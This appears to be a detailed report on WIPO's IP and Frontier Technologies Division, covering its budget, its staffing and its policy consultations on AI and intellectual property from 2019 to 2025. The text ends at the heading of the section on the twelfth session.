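# WIPO's IP and Frontier Technologies Division: mandate, staff and work programme

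## The division's place, mandate, staff and budget

The IP and Frontier Technologies Division of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) works on the policy questions that artificial intelligence (AI), data and other new technologies raise for intellectual property (IP). IP means legal rights over inventions, creative works, brands, designs and trade secrets. WIPO uses "frontier technologies" for fields such as AI, blockchain, quantum computing, virtual worlds and gene editing, but the term has no agreed definition. The division grew out of a Division of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the Director General's office. Its best-known activity is the WIPO Conversation, an open discussion forum that met 12 times from 2019 to 2025. The division is small, costing about 1.2 million Swiss francs a year on the nearest published figure, in an organization that budgets more than 440 million.

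### WIPO and who pays for it

WIPO is a specialized agency of the United Nations, based in Geneva. It administers 28 treaties and hosts the negotiation of new ones. Unusually for a UN agency, it also sells services. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), an inventor can pay a fee to start seeking protection in many countries with one international application. The Madrid System does something similar for trademarks and the Hague System for designs. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* projects an income of 945.0 million francs, with 96 percent coming from such fees and 76 percent from PCT fees alone. Member states' contributions come to 35.2 million, under 4 percent. Director General Daren Tang told the budget committee in May 2025 that WIPO had not raised these contributions in over 25 years, according to WIPO's *Report* (2025) of the session.

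The division earns no fees, so it is funded by the WIPO systems that do. WIPO charges its spending to "unions", the groups of states that belong to each treaty system. It charges costs that belong to no particular union to the unions with money to spare. In 2026/27 these are the PCT (patent) and Madrid (trademark) unions, in a ratio of roughly 93 to 7. Frontier technologies work is not among the activities that WIPO charges directly to any union, so by that rule patent applicants pay for nearly all of it and trademark applicants pay for the rest.

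Member states steer the secretariat, WIPO's permanent staff under the Director General, through the budget. Every two years the secretariat drafts a Program of Work and Budget with tasks, money and performance measures. The Program and Budget Committee, which has 53 member states, reviews the draft and sends it to the Assemblies of WIPO for approval. The budget divides the money among the secretariat's eight top-level sectors and, separately, among 16 expected results, which describe what the spending should achieve. It has no separate lines for divisions. Each sector consists of divisions and departments, whose directors must deliver what member states have approved, according to WIPO's *Activities by Unit*.

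### Sector and reporting line

The division belongs to the Infrastructure and Platforms Sector, under Assistant Director General Kenichiro Natsume of Japan. The sector's work is mostly technical. It runs WIPO's global patent, trademark and design databases, supplies software to about 90 IP offices and maintains the international classification systems. A policy forum is a slightly odd fit there, but the arrangement does put the people who discuss AI close to colleagues who build it.

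The terms of all eight sector heads ended on 30 September 2026 and a new team took over the next day. Natsume kept his sector, Infrastructure and Platforms. Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), a report by an advocacy group critical of the appointments, wrongly states that Natsume and his colleague Marco Aleman exchanged sectors. The report's own list of portfolios has Natsume at Infrastructure and Platforms and Aleman at IP and Innovation Ecosystems, the sectors they already led. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO Director General Announces Leadership Appointments for 2026* lists the same assignments and gives 30 September 2032 as the end of Natsume's term. One caption on WIPO's leadership page wrongly places Natsume in Aleman's sector, but the description that follows is correct.

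WIPO did change its description of Natsume's job. The older description of the sector mentioned AI only as a way to improve databases and tools. The new one gives the sector the lead on WIPO's work where IP meets AI and other frontier technologies. The 2026/27 budget had already put that work in the sector, so the new wording mostly reflects existing practice. The work could overlap somewhat with that of Andrew Staines, whose renamed Global Challenges, Opportunities and Partnerships Sector now covers "emerging IP issues", with health, sports, trade and finance among the examples.

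A June 2024 version of WIPO's page for the IP and Frontier Technologies Division lists Ulrike Till as director, reporting to Natsume. The July 2026 appointments covered only sector heads, and WIPO's leadership page of late November 2026 doesn't list directors. Neither suggests that the division has moved or that Till has left, but neither confirms that Till remains director under the new term.

### What the mandate covers

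WIPO sets out the division's mandate in three sentences, which contain four tasks.

The division's first task is to bring the international community together on emerging issues and policy challenges that concern IP and frontier technologies. WIPO took this wording almost unchanged from Expected Result 2.2, the budget heading for work on emerging IP issues at the global level. In practice, the task means holding meetings where governments, companies, creators and researchers exchange views without taking decisions. The division does not negotiate treaties or other common rules (norm-setting). In the 2026/27 budget, WIPO gives its "sense" that "Member States are not ready to set global norms" in this area for now, and offers a platform for discussing voluntary technical solutions instead. This is the secretariat's assessment and does not formally bar norm-setting, but member states approved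 the budget that contains it.

The division's mandate is to bring people together and to build awareness and understanding of both frontier technologies and their effect on IP. An official advising on whether a machine's output deserves copyright, for example, needs some idea of how the machine produced it.

The division's role in technology adoption is harder to define. It assists member states, industry and others with "knowledge transfer and technology adaptation" of platforms and tools for IP administration that use frontier technologies. For example, it could help an IP office that wants software to compare trademark images. The phrase resembles Expected Result 3.3, which concerns knowledge transfer through WIPO's platforms, but WIPO gives the Infrastructure and Platforms Sector no money under that result in 2026/27. The sector's main budget for equipping IP offices, 16.6 million francs,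 comes under Expected Result 4.5 and goes largely to a separate program that supplies them with business systems. So either this part of the mandate is minor, or much of its cost is met from another unit's budget.

The division's last task is to provide practical resources: guidance, tools and "other means" of helping stakeholders. WIPO says the division does this in cooperation with other units, which is necessary because the specialists in patent and copyright law work in other sectors.

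Several of these neighbouring units also work on AI, and outsiders could easily mistake their work for the division's. The Advanced Technology Applications Center (ATAC), for example, builds AI tools for IP offices and users, including WIPO Translate, a speech-to-text system, image search for trademarks and designs, and classification software. The division, by contrast, deals with what AI means for IP policy.

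The standing committees are made up of member states, which negotiate norms there. WIPO's performance report for 2024/25 (WIPO, 2026) lists AI and patent law among the subjects that the patent committee discussed. The Patents and Technology Sector serves that committee, and the sector responsible for copyright serves the copyright committee. If governments decide to write a rule on AI inventors or on training data, they are more likely to do so in these committees.

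The Committee on WIPO Standards is a more technical body whose standards and recommendations let the computer systems of different IP offices exchange data. Its work also falls within Natsume's sector, under Expected Result 2.1, which covers international norms. The standards program includes a forum for IT leaders from IP offices, which first met in April 2025, and a planned Global Identifier for people and organizations that use the IP system.

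WIPO also has an IP Futures and Knowledge Management Section, whose name is easily confused with the division's. Foresight at WIPO covers the long-run future of the whole IP system, and technology is only one of the forces affecting it. In 2024/25 this work included a survey of 35,500 people in 74 countries on how they see IP, a study of the technological, geopolitical, environmental and demographic pressures on the system, and staff training in scenario planning. For 2026/27 WIPO budgets 1.83 million francs for foresight under Administration, Finance and Management, a heading that also includes the Director General's sector.

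### Staff

Till is a commercial patent lawyer by background, with scientific training. The World Economic Forum's *Ulrike Till* page lists a doctorate in chemistry, an Oxford MBA, and qualifications and practice as both an English solicitor and a German Rechtsanwalt (attorney). The University of Zurich's *Dr. Ulrike Till* has almost the same text but also mentions many years in private practice. Till's specialities were international patent litigation, competition law, settlements and data exclusivity, the rule that for some years stops a rival drug maker from relying on the original manufacturer's test data.

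WIPO names nobody else on the division's page and publishes no headcount for the division. The budget gives posts only by sector. Infrastructure and Platforms has 71 posts in 2026/27, up from 60 in the 2024/25 budget. These are Natsume's post, 5 at director level, 50 professional posts and 15 in the general service category (support staff). WIPO kept its overall total at 1,232, so the increase comes from redistributing posts among sectors. WIPO has not made public how many of the 11 additional posts, if any, went to the division.

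### What the division costs

WIPO budgets 885.1 million francs for 2026/27, of which 56.2 million goes to the Infrastructure and Platforms Sector. Of the sector's share, 2.48 million goes to Expected Result 2.2, which is 4.4 percent of the sector's budget and about 0.28 percent of WIPO's.

This line is the closest published proxy for the division's cost because, within the sector, WIPO assigns only the frontier technologies work to Expected Result 2.2. It assigns standards and classifications to 2.1, databases and customer service to 3.1 and 3.2, digital outreach to 1.1, and systems for IP offices to 4.5. The sector's only performance measure under 2.2 also concerns frontier technologies. The match is not exact, because time that the division's staff spend on other results would appear elsewhere, as would the conference services, buildings and IT that every unit uses. Money that individual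 governments place with WIPO in trust is also separate from the regular budget. Japan's industrial property fund, with an estimated 20.6 million available in 2026/27, is listed under this sector but also covers activities in several others.

The budget's table of priorities lists a larger figure, 4.15 million, next to a promise to "unite thought leaders" on frontier technologies. This figure is not the division's budget, because it also covers the forum for IT leaders and the Global Identifier, both of which WIPO places in its standards program. If the whole 2.48 million is included in the 4.15 million, about 1.67 million is left for those two projects.

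The proxy also excludes some of WIPO's spending on AI policy. Expected Result 2.2 has 22.8 million across five sectors, and the Patents and Technology Sector has a priority line of 2.33 million, nearly as much as the division's line, for discussions on topics that include AI.

The proxy has grown since the previous budget, as these figures in millions of francs show:

| | 2024/25, approved | 2024/25, after transfers to January 2025 | 2024/25, spent | 2026/27, approved |
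|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 857.3 | 857.3 | 778.4 | 885.1 |
| Infrastructure and Platforms Sector | 41.8 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| The sector's share of Expected Result 2.2 | 1.85 | 2.21 | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| That share as a percentage of WIPO's total | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The frontier technologies line rose by 34 percent from one approved budget to the next, while WIPO's total rose by 3.2 percent. The division's sector also grew by 34 percent, but a good part of that growth is a 7.7 million allocation for communication and outreach, a heading under which it had no approved budget in 2024/25. Without that allocation, the sector grew by 16 percent, about half as fast as the frontier technologies line. The line's increase is 12 percent when measured against the 2.21 million available by January 2025. WIPO spent only 1.87 million of that sum, so activity may not grow as much as the allocation.

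The division's headcount can be roughly guessed from its budget. A post in the sector costs on average about 438,000 francs over the two years. If the 2.48 million paid only for posts, it would cover five or six. If the division spends the same 58 percent on personnel as the sector does, it would cover about three, perhaps fewer because a director costs more than the average. Fellows and seconded staff could make the team larger. South Korea, for example, pays for professional officers in three WIPO sectors, including Infrastructure and Platforms.

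### The performance measure and the dispute over budget detail

WIPO has set one measure of performance for this budget, the number and percentage of member states satisfied with its legislative and policy advice on IP and frontier technologies. The target is for at least 90 percent to be "satisfied or very satisfied". There is no baseline, so the first result cannot be compared with an earlier figure.

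The target looks easy to meet. WIPO asks the same question about its advice on patents, trademarks, copyright, traditional knowledge and enforcement, where the baselines run from 98 to 100 percent. A score of 90 percent would be the lowest of the group and still count as success. WIPO has also set no target for the number of states, so a few satisfied replies could be enough. The measure covers advice, which the division's published mandate does not explicitly mention. This part of the budget has no measure for convening, the first task listed in the mandate.

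Some member states have a broader complaint that these documents give too little detail. WIPO used to divide its budget into 31 programs and now divides it into eight sectors. Izquierdo's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that China, Brazil and Canada were among the states that asked for more detail at the Program and Budget Committee's June 2025 session, especially on transfers of money within and between sectors. The secretariat defended the sector model as more efficient and coherent. It offered continued dialogue but no immediate change, and the session ended without resolving the request.

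The complaint holds up in the division's case. A delegate who wants to know what WIPO spends on the division has to infer it from a results table. The sector's tables show that its money for Expected Result 2.2 rose by 19 percent between the approval of the 2024/25 budget and January 2025, but they give no reason for the increase. WIPO's financial regulations leave wide scope for such changes. The Director General may transfer into a sector up to 5 percent of that sector's allocation or 1 percent of the total budget, whichever is higher. The ceiling for Infrastructure and Platforms in 2026/27 is about 8.9 million francs, more than three times what the sector has for frontier technologies.

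## From AI policy unit to first consultations, 2019 to 2020

WIPO first approached AI as a tool for processing IP applications, and only later considered how it might affect patent or copyright law. The secretariat first raised the subject with some member states in September 2017 and, on their advice, surveyed IP offices in the first half of 2018, according to WIPO's *Background Note* (2019). More than 20 offices were already using AI in their administration. At a meeting in May 2018, offices agreed to cooperate on such tools, partly out of concern that some of them would fall behind.

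### Why Gurry took up AI policy

Francis Gurry, then Director General, made AI policy a subject for WIPO in 2019. In January WIPO published a study that found more than 340,000 AI-related patent applications and 1.6 million scientific papers since the 1950s. On 27 September Gurry opened the first WIPO Conversation on IP and AI with seven observations, recorded in WIPO's *Summary of Conversation* (2019). He said that AI was spreading through the whole economy and that companies were investing heavily in it. Countries had "very uneven capacity" in AI, which could widen the gap between them. The public was both amazed and anxious. Governments were writing strategies and starting to regulate. AI raised policy questions in many fields, including IP. Finally, he added, data and supply chains cross borders, so if every country regulated differently, AI systems might not be technically compatible.

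Most of these points would justify almost any organization's interest in AI, but the last is the best argument for an international organization's interest. When the public consultation opened in December, Gurry added a reason more specific to IP, which was that machine learning depends on data, and he placed data "at the heart of intellectual property". *WIPO Begins Public Consultation Process on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy* (2019), a copy of the press release from the picture-industry association CEPIC, includes his full statement.

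### The first Conversation

WIPO wanted to use the first session to work out the right questions. It said beforehand that it did not intend to produce recommendations, proposals for action or a meeting report, though it did publish a summary a month later. It invited only member states and accredited observers, but anyone could watch online.

The 24 panelists agreed on little beyond AI's importance. The patent panel, made up of private-sector users of the patent system, thought that devices invented by AI should be patentable. One member proposed widening the definition of "inventor" to include the person or company that controls the AI. On copyright, one panelist favoured the British rule that treats whoever makes "the arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author. Another thought that most copyright laws could not cover such a work because they require a human creator.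 A panelist on data reported that members of an international association of IP practitioners were split evenly over whether data needed a new IP right.

Gurry closed by proposing "an open and inclusive process" that would depart slightly from WIPO's usual approach, in which governments do most of the talking. The secretariat would write a list of questions, anyone could comment on it, and a second session would discuss the result. He said the purpose was not rule making, which seemed a long way off and was up to governments.

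### The Division of Artificial Intelligence Policy

WIPO's *Proposed Program and Budget for the 2020/21 Biennium* (2019), dated two weeks before the Conversation, gave little sign of these plans. None of its programs has AI in its title, and Gurry's foreword mentions AI once, as a source of tools to help IP offices cope with growing numbers of applications. The new division therefore had no program of its own, and its money presumably came from one with a broader title.

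The division started in January 2020, according to its first director, Ulrike Till, who spoke about eight months later on the law firm Gowling WLG's podcast *Inventor or creator*. WIPO placed the division in the Office of the Director General. That made some sense because its subject affects every kind of IP, and placing it in the patent or copyright sector would have tied it to one of them.

WIPO advertised the director's job in *Director, Division of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* at grade D-1, the lower of the UN's two director grades. The director would report to Gurry, set the division's objectives, manage its staff and oversee the consultation on AI and data. Other duties were to build relationships with member states and industry, coordinate research, speak at conferences and identify "important next steps for policymakers". WIPO also wanted "competitor intelligence", which presumably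 meant keeping track of AI policy elsewhere. The director would also help WIPO judge where new technology could make IP offices more efficient, an early version of the technology-adoption task in today's mandate.

The advertised job was more ambitious than that mandate. WIPO's advertisement repeatedly mentioned "policy formulation", whereas WIPO now describes the division's work mainly as bringing people together and informing them. WIPO also gave priority to IP expertise, requiring candidates to have 15 years' experience in IP but only a "good understanding" of AI and data.

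The exact dates of the advertisement and the appointment are unclear. WIPO calculated the salary, $178,819 a year, with a cost-of-living rate for January 2020, so it probably did not advertise the post much earlier. Till was in the job by about August and told Gowling WLG that lockdown began while she was trying to build the team, which suggests she started in the spring or before. She described the team as small and very new. WIPO also advertised for a junior officer in its *Associate Policy Officer on AI and Data*.

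### The draft issues paper

Gurry had hoped to have the list of questions ready in November. The secretariat published WIPO's *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 13 December, a few weeks before the division began work, and gave the public until 14 February 2020 to comment. The paper listed 13 issues. The secretariat asked whether these were the right ones and whether any were missing, but did not yet ask for answers.

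The first issue, on inventors, shows how the secretariat avoided taking sides. A patent application has to name an inventor, and ownership usually starts with that person. Stephen Thaler, a US-based AI expert, had filed test applications in the US, Britain and Europe for a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor.

The secretariat divided the problem into several questions. Should the law permit or even require an applicant to name the AI as inventor, or should it require a human inventor? If it requires a human, should it specify how to identify that person, or leave this to private arrangements such as company policy, with courts settling any disputes? Does ownership need special rules, or should it follow from inventorship? Should the law refuse patents for such inventions altogether? Elsewhere in the draft, the secretariat asked whether it was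 too early to consider these questions.

It argued for none of these options, but it stated that it "would now seem clear" that AI could generate inventions autonomously. Most of the questions have little practical importance unless that premise is true.

On authorship, the secretariat explained that denying copyright to AI-generated works would favour human creativity over machine creativity, while granting it would put the two on an equal footing and favour a larger supply of works for consumers. It asked whether copyright should require a human creator and, if not, who should own it. One possibility was to give the AI system legal personality, so that it would hold the copyright and people could buy and sell the system much like a company. Another was a separate, weaker right with a shorter term.

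The first training-data question was whether using copyright works for machine learning without permission should count as infringement. The others were how treating it as infringement would affect AI development, whether there should be an exception for research or non-commercial use, whether governments would need to make licensing easier, and how anyone would detect unauthorized use.

IP law already protects some data, such as original works, confidential business information and, in some countries, databases that someone has invested in compiling. It generally doesn't protect the individual facts or readings inside a database. The secretariat asked whether data had become important enough to AI to justify new rights in the data itself, what kinds of data these rights should cover, and whether an owner should be able to forbid use or only to demand payment. It also asked how these rights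 would affect the flow of data that AI developers need.

Only one numbered question covered the gap between countries and what IP policy could do to reduce it, although Gurry had made the gap one of his seven points. A panel at the first Conversation had heard that internet penetration was about 32 percent in Africa and at least 90 percent in developed countries. The secretariat explained the limited coverage by saying that much of the problem, including labour policy and human rights, lay outside WIPO's mandate.

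### Who commented, and what the Max Planck Institute criticised

WIPO received more than 250 submissions. Shortly after the deadline, IPWatchdog (2020), an IP news site, counted 22 member states, more than 100 organizations and more than 100 individuals among the contributors. The states included China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the UK and the US. The final number of states is probably higher than 22, because *Submissions Received on the Draft Issues Paper on IP Policy and AI* lists 14 alphabetically from Australia to Estonia alone. Burundi is the only African country among those 14.

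Gurry said that respondents had welcomed the questions as a "thorough foundation", according to WIPO's *More than 250 Submissions Received on AI and IP Policy Public Consultation* (2020). The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, a leading research centre on IP law, also welcomed the initiative but criticised much of the draft. Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2020), in *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, complained that the secretariat often asked how to change the law without defining the problem.

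They mainly criticised the premise that AI invents autonomously. They asked for evidence of it and pointed out that a WIPO background document from May 2019 had called the possibility "a science fiction". They also said the secretariat had confused inventions that people make with a computer's help, which had caused no trouble in patent law, with inventions that run on a computer, which had caused a lot. The institute proposed three categories: inventions that AI generates without human intervention, inventions that people make using AI, and inventions that contain AI.

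On copyright, Drexl and colleagues objected that the term "AI-generated works" already implied protection and that "output" would be neutral. The secretariat had also asked who should own the copyright in a deep fake before asking whether a deep fake should have copyright at all. The institute saw no need for new exclusive rights in data and thought they would hinder data sharing and keep new firms out of the market. It wanted WIPO to ask whether existing rights blocked access to data. It also noted that the draft barely mentioned trade secrets or trademarks.

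### What changed in the revision

WIPO published its *Revised issues paper on intellectual property policy and artificial intelligence* on 29 May 2020. The paper explains that the secretariat added sections where the draft had a clear gap but, to stay neutral, changed nothing where respondents disagreed. This rule let WIPO avoid controversy, but it also made the most disputed parts of the draft the least likely to change.

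The number of issues rose from 13 to 16, and the number of questions rose more. The revision also added a glossary and new sections on trademarks and trade secrets. The revised figures below come from the edition that WIPO now publishes, *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which it updated in 2026.

| Subject | Questions in the draft | Questions in the revision |
|---|---|---|
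| Inventorship and ownership | 3 | 8 |
| Authorship and ownership | 3 | 8 |
| Copyright works as training data | 6 | 8 |
| Deep fakes | 1 | 4 |
| New rights in data | 8 | 9 |
| Trademarks | 0 | 6 |
| Trade secrets | 0 | 7 |
| Capacity gap between countries | 1 | 2 |

The secretariat dropped its claim that AI could invent autonomously and wrote only that AI's role in invention "is increasing", a change that IPWatchdog's *WIPO Revises and Expands AI Policy Issues* (2020) highlighted. By then the British, European and US patent offices had refused to accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor. The secretariat cited their decisions but left the question open. It first asked whether AI-generated inventions need patents or any similar incentive. It also asked whether an AI system could be a sole inventor or only a joint one with a human, and whether applicants would hide AI's role if the law denied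 patents to such inventions.

The glossary defined "AI-generated" output as produced without human intervention and "AI-assisted" output as produced with "material" human intervention or direction. This only partly addressed the complaint about terms. The secretariat immediately raised the harder question of how much human input should count as material.

The secretariat added some of the Max Planck Institute's suggestions to the text almost word for word, including a question on whether trademark law needs rethinking as consumers rely more on AI. It also now asked first whether deep fakes should have copyright. It seems to have misunderstood one suggestion. The institute had proposed asking whether the disclosure rules, which require an applicant to explain an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, work for inventions that contain AI. It had argued that the issue hardly arises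 for AI-assisted inventions, because a patent needn't disclose the tools used to develop an invention. The secretariat applied the question to "AI-generated and AI-assisted inventions" anyway.

*Intellectual Property (IP) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, criticised the revision for adding nothing on capacity. The revision did add one question on the subject, but it asked about cooperation between countries "of similar technological development", not about what the leaders in AI might do for everyone else.

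In a note to the 2026 edition, WIPO calls the paper's analysis "remarkably accurate". Its questions are still relevant, especially those on training data, but the paper was less likely to be wrong because it only asked questions.

### The second and third sessions

Because of the pandemic, WIPO moved the second session from Geneva in May to online meetings from 7 to 9 July 2020, which made it much more open than the first. On the opening day, WIPO (2020) reported that more than 2,000 people from 130 countries had registered. More than 50 people spoke over the three days. WIPO wrote in its closing press release that over 2,000 people followed the discussions, but this seems to repeat the registration figure, so attendance may have been lower.

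In *A report on the second session in WIPO's conversation*, a law firm's account, Stephens and Bond write that many speakers thought existing law could cope with the AI of the day. The speakers disagreed about works and inventions that AI might generate alone. Many wanted no protection for these. Others warned that people would then falsely claim to be the author or inventor, and some called for a new kind of right.

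Disclosure caused the most debate on the second day. Klaus Grabinski, a judge at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, argued that applicants should have to explain how the AI in an invention is structured and how it works, and that "black box" inventions should get no patent. Others feared that strict rules would expose trade secrets. Several speakers suggested depositing algorithms and training data with an institution, as applicants already do with microorganisms under the Budapest Treaty. It was unclear who would have access or what this would cost.

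On training data, speakers compared countries with flexible "fair use" rules to those with narrower exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Some researchers could copy works to train a system but could not keep or share the copies, which made the exceptions less useful. Some speakers saw a role for WIPO in balancing the interests of AI developers and rights holders. Participants also wanted WIPO to rank its long list of questions. WIPO reported that Gurry promised to study the idea and said the secretariat would start outlining "preliminary considerations" for member states.

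Daren Tang had succeeded Gurry by the third session, on 4 November 2020. The session drew 1,573 registered participants from 133 countries and covered definitions, trademarks, the capacity gap and the use of AI by IP offices, which were most of the topics the second session had left out. According to WIPO, Tang told the meeting that AI had to benefit all countries, including those not at the forefront of adopting it. He also argued against treating AI separately under each type of IP right, and the division had been placed in the Director General's office for much the same reason.

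## A wider remit and practical guides, 2021 to 2025

The division left the Director General's office under Tang, who reorganized WIPO soon after taking over on 1 October 2020. On 3 December a committee of member states approved the eight sector heads Tang had proposed, and their terms began on 1 January 2021. According to WIPO, Tang told the committee that the organization should keep up its core work but also look at IP "from an enterprise and economic perspective". Kenichiro Natsume became head of the Infrastructure and Platforms Sector, which the division joined.

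That move probably came with the 2021 reorganization, and it had certainly happened by the 2024/25 budget, which gave the sector money for frontier technologies. Natsume opened the sixth Conversation in September 2022, but this is weak evidence that the move had happened by then, because Lisa Jorgenson, head of the Patents and Technology Sector, had opened the fifth.

The change of name is easier to date. *Save the date for the Fourth Session of the WIPO Conversation* (2021), an announcement reposted on a blog in May 2021, still used the title "IP and AI". By 4 July, Rodríguez Arguijo's *Registration is now open for the 4th Session of the WIPO Conversation* (2021) used "IP and Frontier Technologies" for the same session. An archived copy of WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies* shows that the division had its new name by 6 October. The page invites readers to register for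 the September session, so WIPO probably wrote it during the summer.

WIPO's *Summary of Fourth Session* (2021) gives the reason for the wider scope. AI was still central, but blockchain, robotics and the Internet of Things were also changing how people invent and do business, and all of these technologies depend on data. Till's *AI & IP*, a set of slides for a talk in January 2022, describes the resulting problem for IP, which can encourage firms to generate data but can also stop others from using it.

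WIPO's page also listed 3D printing, genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces among the frontier technologies. None of these got its own session. Six of the nine sessions from 2021 to 2025 were about AI, and from September 2023 every session dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In practice, the new name let WIPO take up a subject like the metaverse when interest was high, without committing a small division to cover the whole field.

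### Sessions 4 to 12

After the fourth session WIPO planned two or three sessions a year, and from 2022 it held two. The attendance figures below come from the secretariat's summaries of the fourth, fifth (WIPO's *Summary of the Fifth Session* (2022)) and sixth sessions (WIPO's *Summary of the Sixth Session* (2022)), and from WIPO's web pages on the seventh, eighth and twelfth. A dash means WIPO's main pages on the session give no figure.

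| Session | Date | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22–23 September 2021 | Data | Over 1,300 attendees, 110 countries |
| 5 | 5–6 April 2022 | Frontier technologies in IP administration | Over 900 attendees, 117 countries |
| 6 | 21–22 September 2022 | AI inventions | 772 attendees, over 107 countries |
| 7 | 29–30 March 2023 | The metaverse | More than 3,700 registrants, 144 countries |
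| 8 | 20–21 September 2023 | Generative AI | More than 2,000 people, 160 countries |
| 9 | 13–14 March 2024 | Training AI on copyright works | – |
| 10 | 5–6 November 2024 | Whether to protect AI output | – |
| 11 | 23–24 April 2025 | Infrastructure for rights holders and innovation | – |
| 12 | 28–29 October 2025 | Synthetic media | More than 1,700 participants |

At the fourth session, speakers disagreed about who should control data. Kung-Chung Liu thought that regulation should generally favour open access to big data and that antitrust law was too slow to provide it. Jiro Kokuryo argued that ordinary property rights suit data badly, because one person's use of data leaves just as much for everyone else. He proposed data stewards with a duty of loyalty to the people who supply the data. Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri pointed out that developing countries had often adopted rules like the EU's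 privacy regulation in very different circumstances. Uncanny Valley, an Australian music company, described winning the 2020 AI Song Contest with a song that its AI model helped to write, for which it could assign rights only to the human songwriters.

The fifth session, held in April 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, was mostly about software for IP offices. But Rupert Parry, a co-founder of the Audio Intelligence Agency in Australia, said that people were already harvesting digital songs as data without permission. Two years later, the same complaint was the main topic of the ninth session.

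The seventh session, on the metaverse, had the largest published figure of the nine and opened with avatars of Tang and Natsume in a virtual world. By September 2023 the Conversation had returned to AI. At the eighth session, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned against both leaving AI unregulated and letting the industry capture its regulators.

The tenth session considered whether AI output should have copyright at all. According to WIPO's *Program* (2024), it began with a quiz in which the audience judged whether examples were "copyrightable or not". The eleventh covered the systems that identify works, record who owns them and pass on payments. The agenda listed in Rodríguez Arguijo's *11th Session of the WIPO Conversation on IP & Frontier Technologies* (2025) treated infrastructure for training data separately from infrastructure for outputs and also included the EU's AI Act.

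### What the attendance totals measure

WIPO also publishes a running total of participants. On the page advertising the eleventh session, it claimed almost 12,000 over the previous five years, and on a later version advertising the twelfth, it claimed almost 14,000. Both versions gave the number of countries as 172. In a report for the UN dated 30 October 2025, the day after the twelfth session ended, WIPO (2025) reported more than 14,000 attendees from over 174 countries. That total probably leaves out the twelfth session, which would have added 1,700.

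These totals don't match the figures for individual sessions. The second session had more than 2,000 registrations and the third had 1,573. Adding the fourth to eighth sessions brings the sum to more than 12,200. That already exceeds the first total, which should also have included the ninth and tenth sessions. Most likely, some session figures count everyone who registered, while the total counts people who attended.

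WIPO's figures for a single session also vary. For the seventh session, WIPO (2023) reported "interest from over 3,000 people in 140 countries", which is fewer people and fewer countries than in the registration figure. For the fourth, WIPO (2021) first reported that over 1,000 people from 113 countries watched live, but the secretariat reported more people and fewer countries in its later summary.

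The attendance figure for the ninth session may be the least reliable of all. The European Writers' Council, which spoke there, put the audience at over 5,000. Three months earlier, in a statement for the Shanghai International Intellectual Property Forum, Till had used the same number for WIPO's previous "Generative AI Dialogues". Only the eighth session fits that description, and WIPO had put its attendance at a little over 2,000. The Council may have repeated a circulating figure that covered several sessions.

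Even an accurate total would count regular visitors once per session, unless WIPO removes duplicates, and one viewer is enough to put a country on the list. Still, the totals show that an online forum can reach officials and small firms who would never travel to Geneva, which is an achievement for such a small team.

They do not show whether anyone changed a law or an office's guidelines afterwards. To find out, WIPO would have to ask the offices that attended what they later changed and why. It would also have to account for countries' influence on the discussions, since many speakers came to report on laws their own countries had already drafted. Only two of the 15 people listed for the final open-floor session in WIPO's *Program* (2025) for the twelfth Conversation represented governments, those of Kazakhstan and South Korea. Most of the others came from companies, law firms, or groups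 representing performers and rights holders.

### The ninth session: training AI on copyright works

In its 2019 issues paper, WIPO asked whether developers may train AI on copyright works without permission. By March 2024, when WIPO held a two-day event on the subject, creators were suing OpenAI and others over such training. The event opened with a panel that included the creative director of a Zimbabwean comics publisher and an executive from Sony Music.

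Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist in Singapore, explained that developers want these works because a model trained on little data or poor data produces poor output. Polo-Jansen's *The 9th WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies* also reports that copyright works are especially useful because people recognize and enjoy that kind of material. This supports the developers' case for access, but also the creators' case for payment, because their work makes the product better.

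Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, argued for payment because the data is the product of human effort. Speakers discussed basing the amount on how much a developer had used a work or on how much revenue the model earned. Payment based on use requires knowing what is in the training data, so a right to it is worth little unless developers also have to disclose what they used.

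The sharpest disagreement was over the EU's opt-out system, which lets the owner of a work refuse its use for data mining. Nicola Lucchi, a law professor in Barcelona, considered it more protective of owners than US law but thought it could leave European developers with less training data than their American competitors. The European Writers' Council rejected the system, arguing that opting out puts the work and the cost on authors and that companies should have to clear the rights first. In *EWC joined the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Frontier Technologies* (2024), the council demanded authorisation, remuneration and transparency.

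The council, which represents 220,000 authors, also objected to the words "training" and "learning", which it said make a mathematical process sound human. The criticism applied partly to WIPO, which had scheduled a conversation between a neuroscientist and a computer scientist on how human and machine learning resemble each other. The wording matters in the legal argument because people are free to learn from a book, but generally need permission to copy it.

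Despite its complaints, the council did not want a new treaty or softer international rules. It thought existing copyright law was adequate but governments were failing to enforce it. A negotiation could also have produced new exceptions for developers, which the council opposed. Other creators' groups were friendlier to the technology. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, called generative AI "a double-edged sword" but also a powerful ally.

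WIPO made no recommendation. Its account (WIPO, 2024) emphasised Tang's message that training AI was an opportunity as well as a challenge. Tang compared AI with fax machines, video recorders and the internet, each of which had unsettled IP until the law adjusted. The comparison is a little too comforting, because video recorders copied films but couldn't make new ones that compete with the originals. Such competition was among the creators' main worries.

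The last panel probably had more influence on what WIPO did next. In its *Provisional Program* (2024), WIPO asked the panel's speakers to look for arrangements that would let creators keep control while developers got data, including new licensing schemes, copyright levies and technical measures. WIPO built the whole eleventh session around such systems, and the forum it launched in 2026 is also about them.

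### The twelfth session: synthetic media

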